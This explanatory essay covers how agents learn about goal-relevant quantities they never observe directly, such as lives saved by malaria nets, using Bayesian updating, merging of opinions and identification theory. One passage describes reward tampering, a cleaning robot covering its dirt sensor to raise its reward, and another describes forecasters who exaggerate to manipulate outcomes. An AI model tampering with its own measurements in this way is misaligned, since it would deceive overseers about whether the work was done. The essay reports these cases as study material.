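# Learning about goal-relevant quantities that an agent never observes directly

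## Observed quantities, hidden quantities and goals

People and machines often try to bring about things they do not perceive. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. The foundation buys insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect sleepers from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. If the donation works, it saves a child's life, but Alice usually does not see this happen and may never learn of it. Doctors who know a disease only through symptoms and test results are in a similar position, as are governments that try to raise the welfare of a population. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have all studied how much people and machines in this position can find out, and how to act when they cannot find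 out everything.

Alice does get a receipt, and on the Against Malaria Foundation's *Donation to Distribution* page she can look up which distribution of nets her money helped to fund, with pictures and video. For example, an anonymous donor in Detroit gave a single net on 13 April 2007, and the foundation's *My nets* page for that donor leads to a distribution of 3,270 nets that Partners In Health handed out in Neno District, Malawi, in July and August 2008.

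In Giving What We Can's *A spotlight on Against Malaria Foundation's Post-Distribution Survey (PDM) process* (2025), the foundation describes how checks continue after the nets arrive. Surveyors visit a random sample of households, typically 9, 18 and 27 months after a distribution. They record whether the nets are still there, how many people sleep under them, whether people use them correctly and the nets' condition. A separate team then revisits 5% of the households without knowing the first team's answers.

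Such reports can be false. Of six reports on net distributions between December 2011 and February 2012, three mentioned corruption by local health workers, according to GiveWell, a research group that evaluates charities. In one confirmed and one probable case, the workers had registered fake names to steal the unclaimed nets, and in another case somebody had invented two villages. Someone was able to catch these errors. But Alice gave money to save lives, and even a perfect survey of nets would not include lives saved among its four measures.

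### The basic terms

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as Alice or a robot that sorts objects into bins. An observation is a value that the agent receives and can compare with its prediction, as when Alice expects a receipt for $50 and gets one. A latent variable, or hidden quantity, is a variable in a model of the world whose value the agent never observes, such as the number of malaria parasites in the blood of a child in Neno.

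A quantity is goal-relevant if the value of the outcome, as judged by the agent or those it acts for, depends on it. For Alice, it is the number of children who live because of her donation. A proxy is an observed variable that stands in for a goal-relevant quantity. The obvious proxy in Alice's case is the number of nets delivered.

The number of nets a charity delivers is easy to confuse with the number of lives it saves. GiveWell (2017) warns against charities that confuse the two, and reprints a passage in which the philosopher Peter Singer points out that "Most children who receive a net would have survived without it." Singer cites the economist Jeffrey Sachs's estimate that every hundred nets delivered save one child's life a year, and adds that not everyone who receives a net uses it. Use also falls over time, while the count of nets delivered stays the same. In the Democratic Republic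 of the Congo, more than 80% of children under one slept under a net in the months after a distribution, but only around 50% did after two years and approximately 20% after three, according to estimates in GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*.

Whether a variable is latent depends on who is observing. A surveyor who lifts a net and finds a hole observes something that Alice can only infer. In *Latent variable theory* (2008), the psychologist Denny Borsboom argues that the difference between observed and latent variables is purely epistemic. In his account, we treat a variable as observed when we can infer its value from the data with certainty, and as latent when the inference is prone to error. A latent variable can therefore become observed as instruments improve, although some have no prospect of doing so.

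Alice can hold beliefs about latent variables all the same, and revise them. Her prior is the probability she assigns before taking the data into account, and her posterior is the probability she assigns afterwards. The rule that links the two is conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states as follows. When an agent learns the evidence E and nothing more, its new probability for a statement S should be its old probability for S given E:

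P_new(S) = P_old(S and E) / P_old(E)

Suppose Alice starts with a probability of 0.8 that the nets reached the village. She thinks the probability of a favourable survey report is 0.9 if they did and 0.3 if they did not, since somebody might make up the data. After a favourable report, her probability that the nets arrived is (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.92. It rises because she thought a favourable report was more likely if the nets arrived than if they did not.

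The last term is the utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Alice's might be the number of children in Neno who survive the year. An agent that follows a utility function chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. The definition doesn't require the agent to perceive the outcome. Alice's utility function is a world-state objective because it depends on the state of the world, whether or not she ever sees it.

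### How a quantity can be hidden

Quantities stay out of an agent's sight for quite different reasons, and the reason decides whether the agent can do anything about it.

At one extreme, no experiment can provide evidence about the quantity. Kosoy imagines an Alice who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster instead of people in Africa, in a world that behaves the same whether or not the monster exists and whatever its condition. Every observation is then equally probable whether the monster is happy or miserable, so conditioning on her observations never changes Alice's prior about its happiness, however long she watches. Kosoy notes that the well-being of people in Africa is different because it can be measured, even if Alice doesn't measure it herself. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish quantities an agent doesn't perceive from quantities that no observation could reveal.

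More often, the quantity is hidden only until someone checks it, but checking takes effort or does damage. Kosoy describes a machine called Clippy, whose goal is to make paperclips and which has a closed box with levers on the outside. The levers work manipulators that shape scrap metal inside, and the sounds from the box only hint at the result. Clippy can open a shutter to look, but this sends the manipulators into chaotic motion and ruins the metal. It can therefore look occasionally to learn what the levers do, but must otherwise work without seeing inside. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It can see every ball clearly but can't tell whether it is sorting them correctly until it weighs some. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) treats the general case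 in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns a task from a numerical reward for its actions. Researchers in that field usually assume that the program always sees the reward, but in many real problems it does not.

A quantity can also be hidden because it can't be measured until after the decision. In August 2026, GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* described a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to be distributed from 2027 through 2029. Surveyors will eventually find out how many nets arrived and how many people sleep under them, but only long after GiveWell decided to make the grant. These quantities are hidden only temporarily, and late results can still inform later decisions. To decide on the new grant, GiveWell reviewed earlier campaigns. Its researchers compared child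 deaths in households that lived fairly close together on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets, and found that the campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths.

A comparison like that is needed because part of what GiveWell wants to know is counterfactual: it concerns what would have happened otherwise. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the difficulty its standard form. Take a unit u, which may be a person, and two possible treatments, t and c. Write Y_t(u) for the result if u gets t, and Y_c(u) for the result if u gets c. The effect of t on u, relative to c, is the difference

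Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

and nobody can observe both terms for the same u. A particular ten-year-old spends the school year in either the new arithmetic programme or the old one, and the score under the other programme never comes into existence. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. It can look as if there are easy exceptions. Someone who flicks a light switch feels sure the room would otherwise have stayed dark, but the confidence rests on an assumption, and it would fade if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening.

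The effect on an individual can never be observed. Researchers can still estimate the average effect over a population, because it equals the average of Y_t minus the average of Y_c, and they can estimate each average from different people. This is how researchers know that nets work. Cochrane's *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, a 2018 review that pools randomised trials, found that nets cut child deaths from all causes by 17%, saving 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. These figures imply that about 33 in 1,000 children would die in a year without nets and about 27 with them, but nobody can identify the five or six children the nets saved. Founders Pledge likewise tells donors, in *Why saving lives is more complicated than you'd think*, that no one can know for sure whether the person who received a net would have caught malaria without it.

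The average is most of what a donor needs, but GiveWell ran into a case where it also matters which children are saved. In its models, GiveWell had assumed that programmes which reach young children every year or every three years save different children each time. *Are our top charities saving the same lives each year*, from 2024, considers the possibility that the programmes save the same high-risk children repeatedly, in which case they could be saving up to 80% fewer lives in total than GiveWell had thought. The researchers' best guess was that GiveWell had overstated the total by only around 10%, since deaths from the relevant diseases cluster in the first year or two of life. Their argument is reasonable, though nobody can confirm it with a list of the children saved.

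Another person's experience is also hidden. When a nurse asks a patient to rate pain from 0 to 10, the nurse observes a number and infers the pain. Borsboom's *Latent variable theory* gives three conditions for treating a variable as observed through such data, and the pain score plausibly fails all of them. First, the link between variable and data must be deterministic, but a patient may rate the same pain 6 today and 7 tomorrow. Second, the link must be causally isolated, so that nothing else affects the data, but a patient who wants stronger medication may give a higher number. Third, the data must have as many distinct values as the variable, but pain may well have more than eleven degrees. Borsboom concludes that observed variables are rare to nonexistent in psychology, and that psychological variables should count as latent until someone proves otherwise. The nurse will never observe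 the patient's pain directly, but the scores are still evidence about it, as are a wince and a racing pulse.

Finally, the agent's own actions may alter the instrument that measures the quantity. A cleaning robot whose reward rises as the reading on its dirt sensor falls can lower the reading by cleaning the floor or by covering the sensor. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when a learning system has reason to interfere with the process that produces its reward. People also interfere with measurements, as the health workers did when they registered fake names and corrupted the records that others would use to check on the nets. The dirt is hidden only temporarily if somebody can check a second sensor that the robot cannot reach, but if the robot can reach every sensor, the readings cannot show whether the floor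 is clean.

Real goals tend to be hidden in several of these ways at once. GiveWell estimates that its 2026 grant will avert approximately 67,000 deaths. The estimate rests partly on things surveyors can see, such as how many children sleep under nets, and partly on the share of child deaths that malaria causes. GiveWell puts that share at 56% for the areas concerned, using data it considers imprecise. It is somewhat reassured by a study in Sierra Leone that examined tissue samples and found malaria to be a cause in around 43% of deaths. The total is also counterfactual, so no one can ever count the averted deaths directly. GiveWell will find out if the nets fail to arrive, but it may not find out if its malaria share is wrong by a third, because that depends on whether someone funds more tissue sampling.

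Experience will correct some of such an agent's beliefs but may never correct others, and the agent's utility can depend on either kind. Which beliefs does experience correct, and what happens to goals that depend on the others?

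## Why predictions of observations correct themselves

Experience can correct a belief when the belief affects what the agent expects to observe. If a weather forecaster gives rain an 80% chance every day but it rains on only 40% of days, she will notice the mistake within weeks. No one has to point it out to her, because she sees each day whether it rained.

### Learning with a mixture of hypotheses

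Suppose the forecaster has two hypotheses about a town, that it rains on 80% of days or that it rains on 40%, and gives each a prior probability of one half. Her forecast of rain for the first day is the average of the two, 60%. It rains, so her log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51 nats (the unit of log loss). A forecast of 100% would have had a loss of 0, and a forecast of 1% would have had a loss of 4.6 nats.

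She then conditionalizes on the rain, which raises the probability of the wetter hypothesis from 1/2 to (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.6, or 2/3, because rain was twice as probable under it. Her next forecast is therefore about 67%. If the second day is dry, the probability of the wetter hypothesis falls to 0.4. She repeats this every day, and probability shifts towards whichever hypothesis made the actual weather more probable.

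Not knowing the true hypothesis from the start will cost her something, but there is a limit to how much. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives it in a few lines. Write x for the whole sequence of observations up to day n, ν(x) for the probability of that sequence under a hypothesis ν, and w_ν for the prior weight of ν. The forecaster's own probability for the sequence is the weighted sum, or mixture,

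ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x)

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. If the true hypothesis μ is in the set and has prior weight w, then

ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x)

and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w)

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities that the daily forecasts gave to each observation in it. So −ln ξ(x) is the forecaster's total log loss, and −ln μ(x) is the total for someone who knew the true probabilities from the start. The forecaster's total exceeds the other by at most ln(1/w).

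With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the bound is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. It does not depend on the number of days. Starting with a million hypotheses only doubles it, to about 13.8 nats.

On average, no forecast scores better than the true probabilities, so the expected excess each day is zero or more. Since these daily excesses can never add up to more than 6.9, they must shrink towards zero. Hutter (2006) shows in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that the same limit applies to the forecaster's squared errors. With 1,000 hypotheses, she should expect to be more than ten percentage points away from the true chance of rain on at most about 345 days, however long she keeps forecasting.

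Good forecasts also lead to good decisions when the loss depends only on the decision and the next observation. Suppose someone loses a point for getting wet, and also for carrying an umbrella on a dry day. If a person who knew the true probabilities would expect to lose 10,000 points over a long period, then by Hutter's bound the learner with 1,000 hypotheses expects to lose at most about 10,757. The ratio between the two totals approaches 1 as they grow. Alice's loss depends on whether children in Neno live, which she does not observe, so the bound does not cover it.

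### Merging of opinions

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem, in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*, about two people who start with different priors and see the same data. Let P and Q be the two people's probabilities over all infinite sequences of observations. The theorem requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. As the number of observations grows, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two people give to any future event, however distant, goes to zero with probability 1 under Q.

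QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves this by tracking the probability Q assigns to the data so far divided by the probability P assigns to them. Each new observation multiplies this ratio by Q's forecast probability for that observation divided by P's. Under absolute continuity, the ratio settles at a finite positive number, so the multipliers must approach 1, which means the two forecasts come to agree.

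The lecture also runs a simulation in which a sceptic starts out giving heads a probability of 11% and an optimist gives it 89%. They watch a coin whose true chance of heads is 65%. After 600 tosses, 386 of them heads, the sceptic's forecast for the next toss is 63.5% and the optimist's is 64.7%. They still differ noticeably about the distant future. The largest disagreement about any future event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, because a slight difference of opinion about the coin matters more over thousands of tosses than over one. (For a coin with a fixed bias, the lecture points out, the agreement follows from a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.)

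Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe absolute continuity as agreement on what events are possible. Two people can fail to meet this condition even if they agree that any finite run of heads and tails is possible. Suppose one is certain that a coin lands heads half the time and the other is certain that it does so 60% of the time. The first is sure that the long-run share of heads will be 50%, and the second gives that event a probability of zero. They will keep forecasting 50% and 60% forever. *Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves a betting version of the theorem, in which a gambler can discredit at least one of the forecasters by betting successfully against them unless their forecasts converge.

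All these results show only that forecasts of observations merge. Suppose two people read the survey reports from Neno. One thinks the surveyors are honest and that nets hang in 90% of households. The other thinks nets hang in 60% and that the surveyors inflate the count to 90%. Both expect the next report to put the figure at 90%, and when it does, neither has any reason to change their mind. Their forecasts have merged completely, but their beliefs about how many households have nets hanging still differ by 30 percentage points. The mixture bound has the same limitation. If several hypotheses give the same forecasts, the learner can predict perfectly without knowing which hypothesis is true, and data alone will never settle it.

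### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The limit of ln(1/w) assumes that the learner gave the truth some prior weight. Suppose instead that a forecaster considers 99 hypotheses, under which it rains independently each day with a chance of 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, but it actually rains every second day. She will become very confident in the 50% hypothesis and keep losing 0.69 nats a day, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the weather perfectly.

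Part of the guarantee still holds, because the step from the sum to a single term works for any hypothesis in the set, true or false. Her total loss therefore stays within ln 99, or 4.6 nats, of the loss of her best hypothesis. But that hypothesis is poor, and she can't tell this from her score, because someone who forecasts 50% expects to lose 0.69 nats a day and she loses exactly that. She has to think of the alternating pattern herself. If she had given it a prior probability of even one in a million, it would have overtaken the 50% hypothesis within three weeks, because its weight relative to that hypothesis would have doubled every day.

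The natural remedy is a larger set of hypotheses. Ray Solomonoff proposed the extreme version, which gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program could express. If the shortest program for the true hypothesis is K bits long, its weight is 2 to the power −K, and Hutter shows that the total excess loss is then at most K ln 2. For a true hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down, that is about 69 nats. No program can calculate K in general, however, so any real forecaster has to use a more limited method.

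### Actions that nobody takes

The forecaster sees whether it rains whatever she does, but most agents see only the results of the actions they choose. Suppose a charity runs a programme that it knows helps five people a week. It believes a second programme would help four, when it would help seven. If the charity runs the first programme for a hundred weeks, its weekly prediction of five will be right every time, but it will have helped 200 fewer people than it could have.

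The game theorists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called a stable situation of this kind among several players a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, but the players never find out because nobody does.

Such errors tend to run in one direction. If the charity had overrated the second programme, it would have tried it and been disappointed, but an option it underrates stays underrated because it is never tried. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, discuss this as the "hot stove" effect. Their example is managers who drop a new process because it went badly at first and never try it again. They also describe a personnel manager who hires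 only applicants who score above 10 on a test. The manager learns how well high scorers do the job, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. More experience doesn't help, because each round of hiring leaves out the same kind of applicant.

The remedy is to try the neglected option now and then. The charity can learn which programme is better by trying the second one, but only if it can count the people it helps.

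### Predictions that bring about what they predict

So far, the predictions have not affected the events they predict. Now imagine a robot in a burning building whose body does whatever its prediction system expects. If the system predicts that the robot will stand up, it stands up, and if the system predicts that it will stay seated, it stays seated. Both predictions are correct and the loss is zero either way, so learning from prediction errors gives the robot no reason to prefer standing up to staying seated.

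Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction a fixed point if it accurately reflects the forecaster's beliefs once the forecaster has made it. Both of the robot's predictions are fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster who wants the best score will often not report a fixed point. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest forecast gets the best expected score as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. But suppose an analyst publishes the probability that a bank will fail, depositors read it, and the true chance of failure is 40% plus half of whatever the analyst says. A forecast of 80% is then exactly right, and its expected log loss is 0.50 nats. If the analyst says 95%, the bank fails with a probability of 87.5%. That forecast is wrong, yet its expected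 loss is only 0.42 nats, because the exaggeration makes the outcome easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that if the forecaster's influence is limited, other scoring rules can bring the best-scoring report as close as one likes to a fixed point for yes-or-no questions, but not for questions with more than two outcomes.

In medicine, predictions often influence outcomes, because doctors use them to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves the treatment for patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better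 to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

An invented example shows how this can look like success. Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everyone got radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survived six months. Under the new policy, 60% and 20% do. A common measure of a model's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the policy based on the model causes more deaths among patients the model had already ranked low.

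A hospital that looked at the survival rates themselves would notice that 20% is well below the predicted 40%. But if it retrained the model on the new records, the model would predict 20%, the hospital would keep withholding treatment, and 20% would survive, so further retraining would not correct the mistake. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with two groups of patients, that if a model's predicted rates match the actual ones both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has changed nothing. A useful model can also look less accurate after it is introduced. If doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to the patients at highest risk of a heart attack and the drugs work, fewer of those patients have heart attacks than the model predicted.

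### Evidence from human judgement

People do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but they too learn better in some conditions than in others. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if feedback is accurate, plentiful and directly linked to the judgement, and wicked if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth and colleagues retell the story of an early 20th-century physician in New York who was known for predicting typhoid before clear symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his predictions invariably came true because he was carrying the disease from one patient to the next on his hands.

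Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement is flawed and Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions work. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists. Good feedback was one of several factors that separated the two groups. Philip Tetlock found that political experts made no better long-term forecasts than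 untrained newspaper readers, which Kahneman and Klein attribute to the events being too complex for anyone to forecast.

An agent can also receive feedback and ignore it. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that he understood each candidate.

People often compare weather forecasters with doctors. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes a passage from the book *Risk Intelligence* about two studies. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time. But when doctors gave a 90% chance of pneumonia, only about 15% of the patients had it. Feedback is not the only difference between the two groups. If a doctor misses a case of pneumonia, the patient may die, which gives doctors a reason to err on the side of suspecting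 it.

A larger survey, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021), asked 553 primary care practitioners in the United States to estimate the probability of a diagnosis in written cases, and compared their median estimates with ranges from the medical literature.

| Condition | Estimate before test | Evidence | Estimate after positive test | Evidence |
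|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Cardiac ischemia | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

Most of the error was in the practitioners' estimates before the test. For a urine culture, they adjusted their estimates by about the right factor after a result, but they had started much too high. Experience made no consistent difference. Resident physicians, who are still in training, put the chance of pneumonia before the X-ray at 80%, and fully qualified physicians put it at 85%. The qualified physicians were closer on breast cancer, estimating 2% where the residents estimated 5%, but even 2% was several times too high.

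Morgan and colleagues did not test whether feedback would have helped, and part of the difficulty is arithmetic. They also asked about an imaginary disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a test that detects every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people tested, about 51 will test positive and one of them will be ill, so the probability of illness after a positive result is about 2%. The median answer was 95%. The 414 family doctors in Istanbul who took part in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* also answered 95% to a similar question. Answering correctly doesn't require experience with patients, but watching simulated outcomes seems to help. Hogarth and colleagues report that people who could watch such outcomes one after another gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people typically get wrong.

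Doctors rarely see outcomes so clearly, because they treat patients even when they are unsure of the diagnosis. In the American survey, 73% of practitioners said they would prescribe antibiotics for suspected pneumonia even after a negative X-ray, when the probability of pneumonia is 10–19% based on the evidence. Most such patients never had pneumonia, but if they get better after taking antibiotics, the diagnosis looks right to the doctor.

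## When data leave a hidden quantity undetermined

Suppose a clinic tests a great many people for a disease and 30% of them test positive, but nobody ever finds out who was really ill. It is tempting to conclude that 30% have the disease, but real tests miss some ill people and flag some healthy ones. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling*, which estimates how common schizophrenia is from administrative databases, gives the formula that links these figures to the prevalence, the share of people who are ill:

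share positive = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The first product is the share of people who are ill and test positive, and the second is the share who are healthy but test positive. The two can add up to the same 30% in very different situations.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill and positive | Healthy and positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
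| 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 18% | 12% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 30% | 0% | 30% |

The clinic's records would look the same in all three cases, but its doctors would want to act differently. If the prevalence is 20%, two in five of the people who test positive are healthy and don't need treatment. If it is 50%, two in seven of the people the clinic sends home are ill. A clinic that knows nothing about its test can't even rule out that nobody is ill and the test flags 30% of healthy people, or that everybody is ill and the test catches only 30% of them. A second imperfect test isn't enough by itself to determine the prevalence. *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods* points out that two tests supply three independent figures for working out at least five unknowns.

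### What makes a quantity identifiable

Two settings of a model are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible set of observations. The three rows of the table are an example. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, call a quantity identifiable if it has the same value in all settings that are observationally equivalent. In symbols, write P_m for the probability distribution of the observations under setting m. Then a quantity g is identifiable if

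P_m = P_m′ implies g(m) = g(m′)

The share of positive tests is identifiable, but the prevalence is not, because the rows have different prevalences and the same distribution of results.

This problem is different from a shortage of data, though the two are easy to confuse. If the clinic tests 100 people, its estimate of the share who test positive has a standard error (a measure of how far off a sample tends to be) of 4.6 percentage points. With a million people, the standard error falls to 0.05 points, but the results still fit a prevalence of 20% exactly as well as they fit 50%. In *The Identification Zoo*, the economist Arthur Lewbel (2018) separates the two problems by asking whether we would know the quantity if we knew the whole population the data come from. If we wouldn't, a larger sample won't help.

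Lewbel traces the textbook case in economics to Philip Wright, who in 1915 examined an apparent demand curve for pig iron that sloped upwards, as if people bought more when the price rose. Each record of a price and a quantity shows only where supply and demand met. Wright realised that demand had been shifting, so the points traced out the supply curve. More years of the same records would have located the supply curve more precisely, but would not have revealed the demand curve.

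### Beliefs that data never revise

A Bayesian can still calculate a posterior for the prevalence, because conditionalization gives a posterior for every variable in the model as long as the prior probabilities add up to 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that a lack of identification therefore causes no real difficulty. But the posterior may not reflect anything learned from the data.

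Write θ for the part of the model that fixes the probability of the data, and φ for something else that the Bayesian wants to know. For the clinic, θ is the share of positive tests and φ is the prevalence. Bayes' rule for φ, with θ given, is

p(φ | θ, data) = p(data | θ, φ) × p(φ | θ) / p(data | θ)

Since the probability of the data depends on θ alone, p(data | θ, φ) is the same as p(data | θ). The two cancel, which leaves

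p(φ | θ, data) = p(φ | θ)

Given θ, the data do not change beliefs about φ. Florens and Simoni (2021) state this result in general form in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, sums up the drawback as "no Bayesian free lunch".

Suppose two doctors are both certain that one of the three rows in the table is correct. The first gives the rows probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so she expects a prevalence of 28%. The second gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and expects 42%. After a million tests their expectations are unchanged, just as the two readers of the Neno survey reports kept their different beliefs about the nets.

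The posterior for φ can move all the same if the prior links φ to θ. Averaging over the possible values of θ gives

p(φ | data) = Σ p(φ | θ) × p(θ | data)

and the data do revise the second factor. Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a clinic uses an accurate test or a cheap one that misses 40% of cases but never flags a healthy person. She also thinks that clinics in districts where the disease is common tend to buy the cheap test, and her prior probabilities are as follows.

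| | 30% test positive | 6% test positive |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate test | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Cheap test | 0.30 | 0.20 |

At first she gives the cheap test a probability of 0.30 + 0.20, or 50%. After thousands of results, 30% of them positive, only the first column remains, and her probability for the cheap test rises to 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%, although no one has checked the test. The three-to-one ratio in that column was already there before she tested any patients, and her probability will stay at 75% however many more she tests.

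Beliefs about φ also shift when θ limits the values that φ can take, which *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes as indirect learning. If a test never flags healthy people and 30% test positive, at least 30% must be ill. Suppose a statistician starts out thinking that the prevalence and the sensitivity are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. His expected prevalence is 50% before any tests and 58% after unlimited tests, when he still gives some probability to every value from 30% to 100%. A colleague who starts with the same beliefs, except that she is sure the sensitivity is at least 50%, ends up at 43%. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* points out that the effect of the prior doesn't disappear as data accumulate in such models, and proposes checking a conclusion against a class of priors near the one the researcher chose.

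A strong enough assumption will make almost anything identifiable. Florens and Simoni give the example of data that depend only on the sum of two unknown numbers. A prior that requires the two numbers to be equal turns a sum of 10 into 5 and 5, but nothing in the data supports that split over 9 and 1. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* studies what happens when a researcher gives such an assumption a prior probability, instead of imposing it, and updates that probability on the data. In some models the probability never changes, and in others it changes but the data can never fully refute or fully support the assumption.

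### Ranges instead of single answers

A clinic that knows a little about its test's accuracy can narrow the possible prevalence to less than the full range of 0 to 100%. If the sensitivity is at least 0.60 and the specificity at least 0.85, then 30% positive results imply a prevalence between about 18% and 50%. The prevalence is partially identified, meaning that the distribution of the observations narrows it to a set of values rather than a single one.

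The economist Charles Manski pioneered this approach in 1989, and its simplest use is for missing data. Suppose surveyors in Neno reach 80% of households and find nets hanging in 60% of those. The households they missed might all lack nets or might all have them, so the overall share with nets lies between

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48

and

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68

The width of the range, 0.20, is the share of households that the surveyors missed. Visiting ten times as many households won't narrow it if the surveyors again miss one in five. An analyst who reports 60% assumes that the missed households are like the others, though families may be away for reasons that also affect whether they have a net up. The weaker assumption that missed households are no more likely than the others to have a net up gives a range from 48% to 60%. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference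 with Missing Data* (2026) shows that narrowing such worst-case bounds requires extra information or assumptions, and proposes AI-generated measurements as a source of that information.

Manski applied the same reasoning to treatment effects, where the missing data are the unobservable outcomes in Holland's Fundamental Problem. Suppose half of a group of patients choose a treatment and 70% of them recover, while 50% of the other half recover without it. If everyone had taken the treatment, the recovery rate would have been between 35% and 85%, since nobody knows how the untreated half would have fared. If no one had taken it, the rate would have been between 25% and 75%. The average effect therefore lies between −40 and +60 percentage points. This range is half as wide as the −100 to +100 possible without data, but it still includes both benefit and harm.

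*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 and gave them up because they were often very wide. His complaint is fair if researchers stop at those bounds, but *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) defends them as a starting point, arguing that identification isn't all or nothing. Starting with the bounds lets readers see how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from each further assumption.

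Many scientists would rather choose one of the theories that fit. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) mainly criticizes the habit of making this choice by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation. He quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who accepted that the choice must be partly arbitrary but didn't explain why anyone has to choose. He also quotes the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who reports the usual reply that most thinkers see no reason to "believe the least we can get away with".

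Solomonoff's method applies a version of Occam's razor by giving more weight to shorter programs. This doesn't harm forecasts here, because observationally equivalent hypotheses make the same forecasts. But if the clinic used these weights to choose between prevalences of 20% and 50%, its choice would depend on which row of the table takes fewer bits to write down. Manski knows of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and advises policymakers to consider the whole range when choosing actions. This advice seems right for the clinic, where preferring the simplest row would mean assuming a perfect test.

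### Test scores and the ability behind them

Psychologists ran into a related problem that persists even when they know every parameter of the model. Early in the 20th century, Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well on one school test tended to do well on others, and explained this by a general ability that he called g. In his model, the result x of test j is

x_j = λ_j g + e_j

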